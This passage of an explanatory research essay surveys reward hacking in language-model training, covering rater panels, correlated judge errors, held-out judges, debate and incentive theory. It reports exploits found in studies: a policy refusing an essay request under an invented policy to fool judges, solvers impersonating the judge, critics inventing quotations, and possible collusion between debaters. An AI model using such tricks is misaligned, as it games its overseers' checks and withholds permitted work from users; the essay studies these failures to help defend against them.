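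*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six rules for choosing an answer from the scores of five judges. The rules included the mean, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, but not the median or a vote. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems, where answers could be checked exactly, and each rule chose one answer per problem. The mean chose a correct answer on 12 problems, the best single judge did so on 9, and no rule did so on more than 13. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems, so every rule chose a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available. The small model solved only about 3 percent of problems per attempt, so these counts are too low to reveal a modest difference between rules.

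Another option is to leave disputed answers out of training. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with language-model judges that marked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. Averaging the judges' marks did no better than using the best judge alone. A version that gave confident judges more weight and dropped answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge used alone on two benchmarks. If this version dropped the answer that fooled a rater in the three-rater example, training would neither reinforce nor discourage that answer.

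All these panels take more memory and computing to run than one rater. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

### Good on every count

The log-sigmoid reward that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 came with a rule for combining several raters. For each quality $i$, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, they choose a reference answer and call an answer good if it would beat the reference in a vote. The reward is

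$$u(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. Each term is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on one count. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the chances, and if the judgements are independent, the product is the chance that the answer is good on every count. As with a single quality, training at $\tau = 1$ then multiplies each answer's starting probability by this chance.

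In the three-rater example, the honest answer gets $3 \times \log 0.731 = -0.94$, and the answer that fools one rater gets $\log 0.998 + 2\log 0.378 = -1.95$. Their chances of being good on every count are 0.39 and 0.14, so training at $\tau = 1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the honest answer by about 2.7. An answer that fools two raters gets −0.98, which is still slightly lower than the honest answer's score, whereas under the plain logistic sum it scored higher than the honest answer.

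The two rules differ mainly in how low scores affect the total. A logistic score can't fall below zero, so a very low rating lowers the total hardly more than a mildly low one. The logarithm of that score keeps falling by about a point for every point below the bar, and high scores from other raters can't make up the loss. The logarithmic rule therefore behaves somewhat like the minimum and has the same weakness. If one faulty rater gives a good answer −20, the total is at best about −20.

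Wang and colleagues compare the log-sigmoid sum with a plain sum using two answers rated on two qualities. The first answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each quality, while the second has a 45 percent chance on one and a 99 percent chance on the other. A plain sum treats the answers as equal, because their raw Bradley-Terry scores relative to the reference are $2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39$ and $-0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39$. Their chances of beating the reference on both qualities are $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and $0.45 \times 0.99 = 0.45$, so the log-sigmoid sum makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely relative to the second.

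The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single answer. Helpful answers may be riskier in general, but for any given answer, a verdict on its helpfulness must not change the chance that it passes on harmlessness. This assumption is more plausible for two different qualities than for three raters of the same one. If the three raters were exact copies, the honest answer would pass all of them with probability 0.731, but the formula would give 0.39. Counting one judgement three times has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\tau$ by three, so redundant raters weaken the KL penalty.

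The method uses reference points instead of weights. A quality with a low reference soon stops adding much to the reward, so training then works more on the others. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, while for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile. When combining the two for best-of-n selection, they lowered the references to the starting model's median. For reinforcement learning, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile.

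They tested the rule with two reward models of 220 million parameters each, one trained on votes about helpfulness and the other on votes about harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger held-out rater scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the starting model. There was little reward hacking at short distances, so the gain there probably came from requiring both qualities. At longer distances, the weighted sum won less often as hacking set in, and the gap grew. The log-sigmoid sum also produced more answers with similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

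The measure of success somewhat favours the method, since it counts exactly what the log-sigmoid sum is designed to increase. The held-out rater was also trained on the same votes as the two it was checking, so it may have missed mistakes that all three made. In separate tests on helpfulness, the transformation needed both parts. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw score.

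Later tests have been less favourable. In Fu and colleagues' test, the log-sigmoid reward didn't stop reward hacking, and the policy did slightly worse than the starting model after correction for length. Without the correction, it won 53.8 percent of comparisons, and on another benchmark, MT-Bench, it scored 4.82 to the starting model's 4.56. The test used a single rater, so it covers the reward's form but not the rule for combining raters.

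*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing the rule, though that wasn't its aim. It asked four language models whether a solution was correct and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities they assigned to "yes". Apart from the division by four, this has the same form as the log-sigmoid sum. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. One of the four raters was the model in training, so the raters weren't fully independent of the model they judged. The experiment also had no reference answers.

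### Raters who exaggerate and systems that inflate

Voting theorists have long studied a related problem, in which the voters themselves are dishonest. Suppose three teachers think an essay deserves 4, 5 and 9 out of 10, and the third wants the final mark to be as close to 9 as possible. Under the mean, an honest report gives 6, and exaggerating to 10 raises the mark to 6.33. On a scale without an upper limit, the third teacher could report 18 and get exactly 9. Under the median, the mark is 5 whether the third teacher reports 9, 10 or 18.

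A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to the people who compare answers for a reward model. Its method estimates each person's preferences separately and combines them with a cautious form of the median, and the paper proves that the result is approximately strategyproof. In the setting it analyses, exaggerating a preference without reversing it does not harm the final policy, because the policy depends mainly on whether each median is positive or negative.

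The median can fail when people have other motives. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) models people who adjust their reports to have an equal chance of supplying the median. Their reports converge on an arbitrary common point, which may not match what any of them believes.

These results don't carry over directly to a system that inflates its own score. A voter who exaggerates controls one vote and wants the outcome to match a particular view, while a system in training can try to influence every rater and gains from any higher total. Even if all the raters report honestly, the system can change what they see. The median limits the effect of one extreme score in both cases, but a guarantee against dishonest voters doesn't cover a system that can fool two honest raters.

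A closer match is bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to rank a candidate higher. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses bribery to study leaderboards that combine a model's results on many tasks. Each task acts as a voter, and a developer "bribes" it by training a model on its test questions. The paper calculates how many tasks a developer would need to cheat on to move a typical model to first place, assuming that cheating gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

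| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Pairwise majority requires the model to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. The mean win rate is the share of models that the model matches or beats on a task, averaged across tasks.

The median was no better than the mean on BIG-Bench Hard. Cheating on half the tasks is enough to control a median, just as fooling two raters was enough in the three-rater example. The mean also does better here than in that example because scores can't exceed 100 percent, so no single task can contribute an extreme value like the 6.

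The win rate limits the margin more tightly. A strong rival already beats almost every other model on each task, so taking first place on one task gives only a small lead over that rival. A few such leads can't make up for large deficits elsewhere, so a model would have to cheat on nearly the whole benchmark to overtake the rival. But adding or removing other models can change the ranking, and small differences in scores can have a large effect. For these reasons, HELM Capabilities, a 2025 leaderboard from the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, used mean scores instead of win rates.

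Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to cheat on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because they found the smallest sets for both benchmarks with standard software, and a model in training only needs to come across an exploit that works, even if another would require cheating on fewer tasks.

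## When does adding raters fail to help?

Raters can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. No way of combining their ratings stops an exploit that fools all of them. A panel's value therefore depends on how often its members are wrong together, and we can use that rate to calculate how many independent raters the panel is equivalent to.

Suppose each of $J$ raters makes errors that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of each rater with every other rater. That gives $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the sum by $J$, and so divides its variance by $J^2$:

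$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right)$$

If the errors were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The *effective number of raters* is the number of independent raters whose average would be as accurate as the panel's:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

The table works this out for five raters with $\sigma = 1$.

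| Correlation, $\rho$ | Variance of the average error | Effective number of raters | Most that any number of raters could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding raters reduces the error that each rater makes independently, but a variance of about $\rho\sigma^2$ remains however large the panel is, where $\rho$ is the correlation between raters' errors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each rater's error. When the correlation is 0.8, a fifth rater barely reduces the variance, and later raters reduce it even less.

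### How independent are real judges?

Adding raters helps little when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were worth about 2.18 independent judges. The first five alone were worth 1.96.

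A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the vote was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if they had voted independently, the expected number would have been less than one.

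On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because a developer may not know beforehand which judge will be best. Established methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even with access to the correct labels.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. The judges also labelled fixed sentences that nobody had written to fool them. Training pushes a policy toward answers that score well, so it may turn up shared mistakes that rarely appear in a fixed test.

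### Why agreement proves little

A developer might hope to spot these mistakes by watching for disagreement between raters. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails by splitting each rater's error into two independent parts, $e_j = c + u_j$. Every rater makes the shared error $c$, while $u_j$ belongs to rater $j$ alone. Then

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

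Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which is also what Coste and colleagues' penalty subtracts. A shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it doesn't change those distances. For the three panels in the table, the expected disagreement is 0.80, 0.56 and 0.16, and the panel with the least disagreement has the least reliable average.

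Further analysis of the same scores can't reveal an error that all the raters share. Suppose all five raters give answer A an 8 and answer B a 6. A may really be two points better, or both answers may deserve a 7, with every rater scoring A a point too high and B a point too low. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer can't distinguish them without evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

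Outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer audits the panel against a stronger judge that makes independent errors with variance $\tau_0^2$, each of that judge's mistakes looks like a mistake that the whole panel shares. A panel whose average error has a variance of 0.44 would appear to have a variance of 0.94 if $\tau_0^2$ were 0.5. If the stronger judge instead shares the panel's mistakes, the audit misses them and underestimates the panel's error.

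Two outside standards can fix the first problem. The developer measures the panel's errors against each standard and takes the covariance of the two sets of measurements. The standards' own mistakes cancel on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards that work differently from each other, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. When they compared two held-out judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

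Disagreement can still show where raters are individually unsure, but even this has been of limited use for improving them. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to choose which answers people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because their reward models all came from the same language model.

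### How selection amplifies a shared error

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, the panel has probably overrated the winner. If the panel's average error is normally distributed with variance $v$, the chance that it exceeds $t$ on any one answer falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2v}$. The largest error among $K$ answers should therefore be near the $t$ where $K e^{-t^2/2v} = 1$, which is $t = \sqrt{2v \log K}$.

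Afrin and Shihab prove a matching upper bound. On average, the panel's score for the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, plus any constant amount by which the panel overrates every answer to that prompt. The chosen answer's true quality is below that of the best of the $K$ answers by at most twice the square-root term. Both results assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution.

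The next table gives the square-root term for the best of 32 answers, again with $\sigma = 1$.

| Correlation, $\rho$ | 1 rater | 5 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 2.36 |

Selecting from 1,024 answers instead of 32 doubles $\log K$ and raises every figure by 41 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, going from 5 raters to 50 lowers the bound by only 2 percent.

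These are upper limits, and actual overstatement can be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, it never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. The bound is also for selection from a fixed number of answers, so it doesn't automatically apply to reinforcement learning. During training, a policy changes its answers in response to the scores, and it may move to answers where the raters' errors are larger or more alike.

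Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. In their first audit, a panel of four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. When one small language model wrote 32 answers per prompt, using the panel instead of a single rater reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 points on a standardised scale. With another language model, the overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69. The true quality lost through bad choices fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second. However, they measured "true" quality with another reward model and compared the panel with only one particular rater.

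Their comparison of six combining rules, described earlier, was part of a second audit that removed both weaknesses. In it, they used problems with known answers and tested all 31 possible panels of the five raters. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single rater did on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Averaging also produced less exaggerated scores, but it improved the choices only slightly.

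The theory gave no useful guarantee for these raters when the variance was estimated from 80 pairs of answers, because the resulting limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### A more hopeful theorem

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It proves that averaging $n$ reward models brings the trained policy's true reward closer to the best achievable under the KL penalty. The upper bound on the expected shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so using four times as many raters roughly halves that bound.

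The proof assumes that the raters are drawn independently from the same source, that all scores are bounded, and that the average score for every answer approaches its true reward as raters are added. The last assumption rules out a shared error. Together with independent draws, it corresponds to $\rho = 0$ in the first table, where the standard deviation of the average error also falls as $1/\sqrt J$.

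The paper's example of such draws is different training runs of the same reward model. But if the people who supplied the votes tended to prefer long answers, every run would reflect some of that preference, and averaging the runs would not remove it. Suppose each rater overrates long answers by 2 points. With a KL penalty strength of $\tau = 1$, the policy that is best for their average reward makes the odds of a long answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they should be. Averaging a thousand such raters would leave that factor unchanged, and adding more would bring the policy closer to the best one for this biased reward.

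Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. The experiments in their main text test other parts of the theory, so they don't show how well its assumptions fit real panels.

One proposal is to ask voters how much better one answer is, because votes that record only the winner don't limit how large a reward model's errors can be. Recording margins might make each reward model more accurate, but it wouldn't correct a preference for longer answers that the voters share.

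### Training against a panel

Experiments from 2023 had already shown that the source of the raters matters. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of panel. Some panels used reward models built from language models that had been trained separately, from different random starting points. Others used copies of one language model that differed only in their later training as reward models. The first kind was harder to game when a policy was trained against it, probably because the copies had more associations in common. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, since every member still gave high scores to some bad outputs, such as the overlong summaries described earlier.

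In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a panel of four raters from different model families didn't prevent accuracy on school mathematics from collapsing as the reward kept rising, though the reward rose more smoothly than with a single rater. With one rater, the policy had written vacuous phrases declaring that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and had repeated the final answer endlessly. With the panel, it found similar templates that most of the raters endorsed. The paper compares this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever a question proposes.

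Giving a single rater the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked better than adding three more raters. In a separate run, the researchers put the correct answer into the single rater's instructions for 10 percent of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. When they did this for 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly.

The paper suggests that these problems anchor the rater's notion of correctness. The logarithm in its reward may also have helped. If a rater's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90 to 99 percent, the policy gains 0.1 points. If the rater can see the correct answer and gives the wrong one a 0.1 percent chance of being right, the policy loses about 7 points relative to a correct attempt. The method doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so one such loss could offset the small gains from many other problems. These were short problems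 with a single numerical answer, and a correct answer is harder to supply for an essay or a long piece of research.

### Checking with a held-out rater

A panel can't reveal errors its raters share, so a developer can keep some raters out of training as a check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter. If the gap widens during training, the policy is probably learning to score well with the training judge specifically.

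Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions and used three held-out judges. A single language-model verifier checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question, and marked each criterion as a pass or a fail. The reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as passes, so it was bounded.

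Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92 percent in both subjects. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit that all three held-out judges rejected.

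| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training on science questions with the weaker verifier, all three held-out judges rejected three in four of the newly credited criteria. The true share of undeserved credits may be higher, because this count excludes criteria that only one or two judges rejected. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

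The better verifier helped a great deal, but the two verifiers failed in similar ways. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer hadn't made, or accepted an answer because it was on roughly the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the better verifier, in nearly the same proportions. If the two also make them on the same answers, a panel of both would help much less than two independent raters. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train against such a panel.

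Raters can also share an error because they share instructions. Strong judges preferred the answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model's when they used the rubric, but their preference reversed when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Having some judges work without the rubric exposed this problem, which adding more judges with the same rubric wouldn't have done.

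The researchers also propose a check that needs no second rater. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the developer calculates how much less probable those answers would be without it. This gap should narrow as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the check wouldn't reveal flaws in the rubric, because a policy can learn a flawed rubric too.

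### When the held-out rater is fooled too

A held-out rater is useful only if the exploit doesn't work on it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a case in which the exploit also worked on the held-out rater. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained each policy against one small judge and used the gold judge as the held-out rater to check the results.

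With judges that didn't reason, the training score rose towards 9 while the gold score eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern. A larger judge only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, which would normally be a sign of success.

The answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, were useless. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, but the judge still failed to catch the trick.

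The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing half of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy scored 89.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent. The policy scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts.

Comparing answers during training didn't prevent gaming. The researchers trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that picked the better of two answers, and rewarded each answer by its win rate against the others in its group. The policy learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, which made the rival answer seem to have ignored them. It scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

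The small judges and the gold judge were far from independent, because the reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's written reasoning and may have copied its blind spots too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the resulting policies no longer fooled the gold judge. Yet on ordinary answers, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained without the step agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained with it (85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale), so agreement on ordinary answers did not reliably predict which exploits would transfer. The effect also depends on the policy, since policies trained from two other starting models did less well on Arena-Hard. Each policy trained against one judge, so the study doesn't show what a panel would have done, but a panel that included GPT-4.1 and the gold judge would have approved the essay refusal.

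### Adding an opponent instead of a rater

Another approach is to give the rater help with the answer it is judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to argue against its own solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.)

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. One copy of the policy, the solver, answered a competition-style mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, read the solution and argued against it. The judge read both and gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received $1 - r$. Training updated the same model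 for both roles.

The researchers compared this with a solver that had the same judge but no critic, and with a solver rewarded using the correct answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The critic is therefore valuable for tasks without known answers, where a developer can't see the peak and stop there.

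The solver without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Asking the judge eight times didn't help, because repeated verdicts from one model average out its randomness but not its consistent mistakes. A critic's reward is lowest when the solver fools the judge completely, so training pushes the critic to look for those mistakes.

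The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking. Still, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to hacking even sooner than showing it one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

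Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the original judge, but it helped when the judge was weakened by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, one criticism gave less protection than before, and adding the solver's reply raised accuracy almost to the level of the original debate.

The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. It still used bold type and emphatic language, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because the developer deploys only the solver's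 first answer, but they say the critic's behaviour doesn't inspire confidence.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a different model and easier problems, according to Kenton and colleagues. Solvers became more accurate, but critics increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easier problems left too little to learn, and that Wells and colleagues had to limit the model's reasoning to compensate.

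Both experiments used mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. Nobody yet knows whether debate works as well for advice or writing, where a persuasive objection may be harder to tell from a sound one. Debate also fails if the two players stop competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and propose starting debate training before a model has learned to collude.

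## How much weight should a signal get if it can be gamed?

Critics and held-out raters make a signal harder to game, but the system can sometimes still game it, so a designer has to decide how strongly to train on it. Employers face the same kind of decision when they choose how much of someone's pay to tie to an imperfect measure of their work.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Some teachers also inflated the scores directly. In 1989, a South Carolina school caught a teacher who had given her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating.

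Suppose the test measures basic skills and nothing measures higher-level thinking. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best payment per unit of measured basic skill is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more teaching of thinking. The fraction is the amount of teaching of thinking that each extra unit of basic skills displaces. It depends on how much doing more of one task raises the cost of the other ($C_{12}$) and on how quickly the cost of teaching thinking rises ($C_{22}$). If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best payment is 0.5. If basic skills displace no thinking, the best payment is 1. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the fraction is negative and the best payment exceeds 1. A signal's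 weight therefore depends partly on what the other signals do not measure.

The best weight can also be zero. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and time spent on speed can't be spent on detail, the builder will respond to any bonus for speed by putting all effort into speed. A fixed fee works better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

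This result depends on the builder doing some good work even without a bonus. A similar condition usually holds for language models, because they can already give useful answers before reinforcement learning begins. If the designer gives a bad signal no weight, the model keeps that ability.

### A simple case with inflation

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an agent who can manipulate the measure. The best incentive then balances the extra work it encourages against the waste from manipulation.

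Let the agent choose an amount of real work, $a$, and an amount of inflation, $i$, at a total cost of $a^2/2 + i^2/2$. The designer gains one point per unit of real work and nothing from inflation. The measure is $a + ki$, so $k$ is the credit it gives to a unit of inflation. If the reward is $w$ times the measure, the agent raises each activity until its marginal cost equals what it earns:

$$a = w, \qquad i = wk$$

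The value of the whole arrangement is the real work minus the cost of both activities:

$$w - \frac{w^2(1+k^2)}{2}$$

This is highest at $w = 1/(1+k^2)$, where it equals half of that weight.

| Credit for inflation, $k$ | Best weight | Value at the best weight | Value at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.5 |

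The best weight equals the share of the measured score that comes from real work. When $k = 2$, the agent produces two units of inflation for each unit of work. Each unit of inflation adds twice as much to the score as a unit of work, so only a fifth of the score comes from real work. Lowering the weight doesn't change that share, but it reduces the effort the agent puts into inflation.

Setting the weight too high loses more value than setting it too low by the same factor. Half the best weight still gives 75 percent of the best value, while twice the best weight gives no value. A designer who is unsure of $k$ should therefore lean towards a lower weight, at least in this model.

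Economists call the match between a measure and the goal *congruity*. Budde, an economist at the University of Bonn, traces the study of it to Feltham and Xie (1994). *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for how much it distorts effort and one for its risk. In our example, distortion can be drawn as the angle between two arrows, one for the goal with coordinates $(1, 0)$ and one for the measure with coordinates $(1, k)$. The angle is 27 degrees at $k = 0.5$ and 63 degrees at $k = 2$, and the best attainable value is 0.50 times its squared cosine.

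### Adding a second rater

Suppose two raters both have $k = 2$, but each falls for a different trick. A unit of either trick then raises their average by one point instead of two. If the total weight is $W$, the agent does $W$ units of real work and $W$ units of each trick, for a value of $W - 3W^2/2$. The best total weight is 1/3, and the value rises from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 0.50 for a perfect measure.

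If the same trick fools both raters equally, the value stays at 0.10 and the best total weight stays at 0.2. Even a thousand raters fooled by that trick would leave the value at 0.10. If a different trick fooled each rater, five raters would bring the value to 0.28 and ten would bring it to 0.36. The weight a panel deserves, like its effective number of raters, therefore depends on whether the raters are fooled by the same trick as well as on how many there are.

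A shared trick is easier to remove if it fools the raters to different degrees. If the first rater reports $a + i$ and the second reports $a + 2i$, twice the first score minus the second is exactly $a$, which restores the full value of 0.50. A length penalty similarly subtracts something correlated with the trick. But a negative weight also rewards the agent for displeasing the second rater, perhaps by leaving out something good that only this rater notices. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative weight can fail if the agent can lower the negatively weighted score without effort, in which case it may be best to offer no incentive.

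### Where the pay model fails for AI training

The exact weights don't carry over to language models. In the pay example, the agent's effort counts as a loss, so the best weight limits it. A designer who doesn't care about the model's effort would want a different weight. With $k = 2$, each unit of real work comes with two units of inflation, and the compromise at 0.2 is no longer the best choice. Raising the weight always helps if a unit of inflation does less than half a point of harm, but any positive weight makes things worse if it does more.

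The example also assumes that inflation gets steadily harder, but models can often repeat an exploit cheaply once they have found it.

$k$ is not fixed either. A designer might measure it as 0.5 before training and choose a weight of 0.8. If an exploit with $k = 2$ then emerges during training, the value falls from 0.40 to −0.80, which is worse than leaving the model alone.

In training, the effect of a reward's weight depends on the strength of the KL penalty. If there is only one reward, GRPO cancels its weight by dividing by the standard deviation.

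Finally, workers dislike unpredictable pay, so noise is a reason to weaken their incentives. Training a language model maximises average reward, so unpredictability alone is not a reason to weaken the incentive. Noise still matters in training because strong optimisation searches for unusually high scores, and some of those scores result from unusually large mistakes by the rater.

### When the largest errors decide the result

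*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical essay from 2023, examines when this happens by treating a score as true quality plus an independent error. The average quality of answers scoring above a threshold then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

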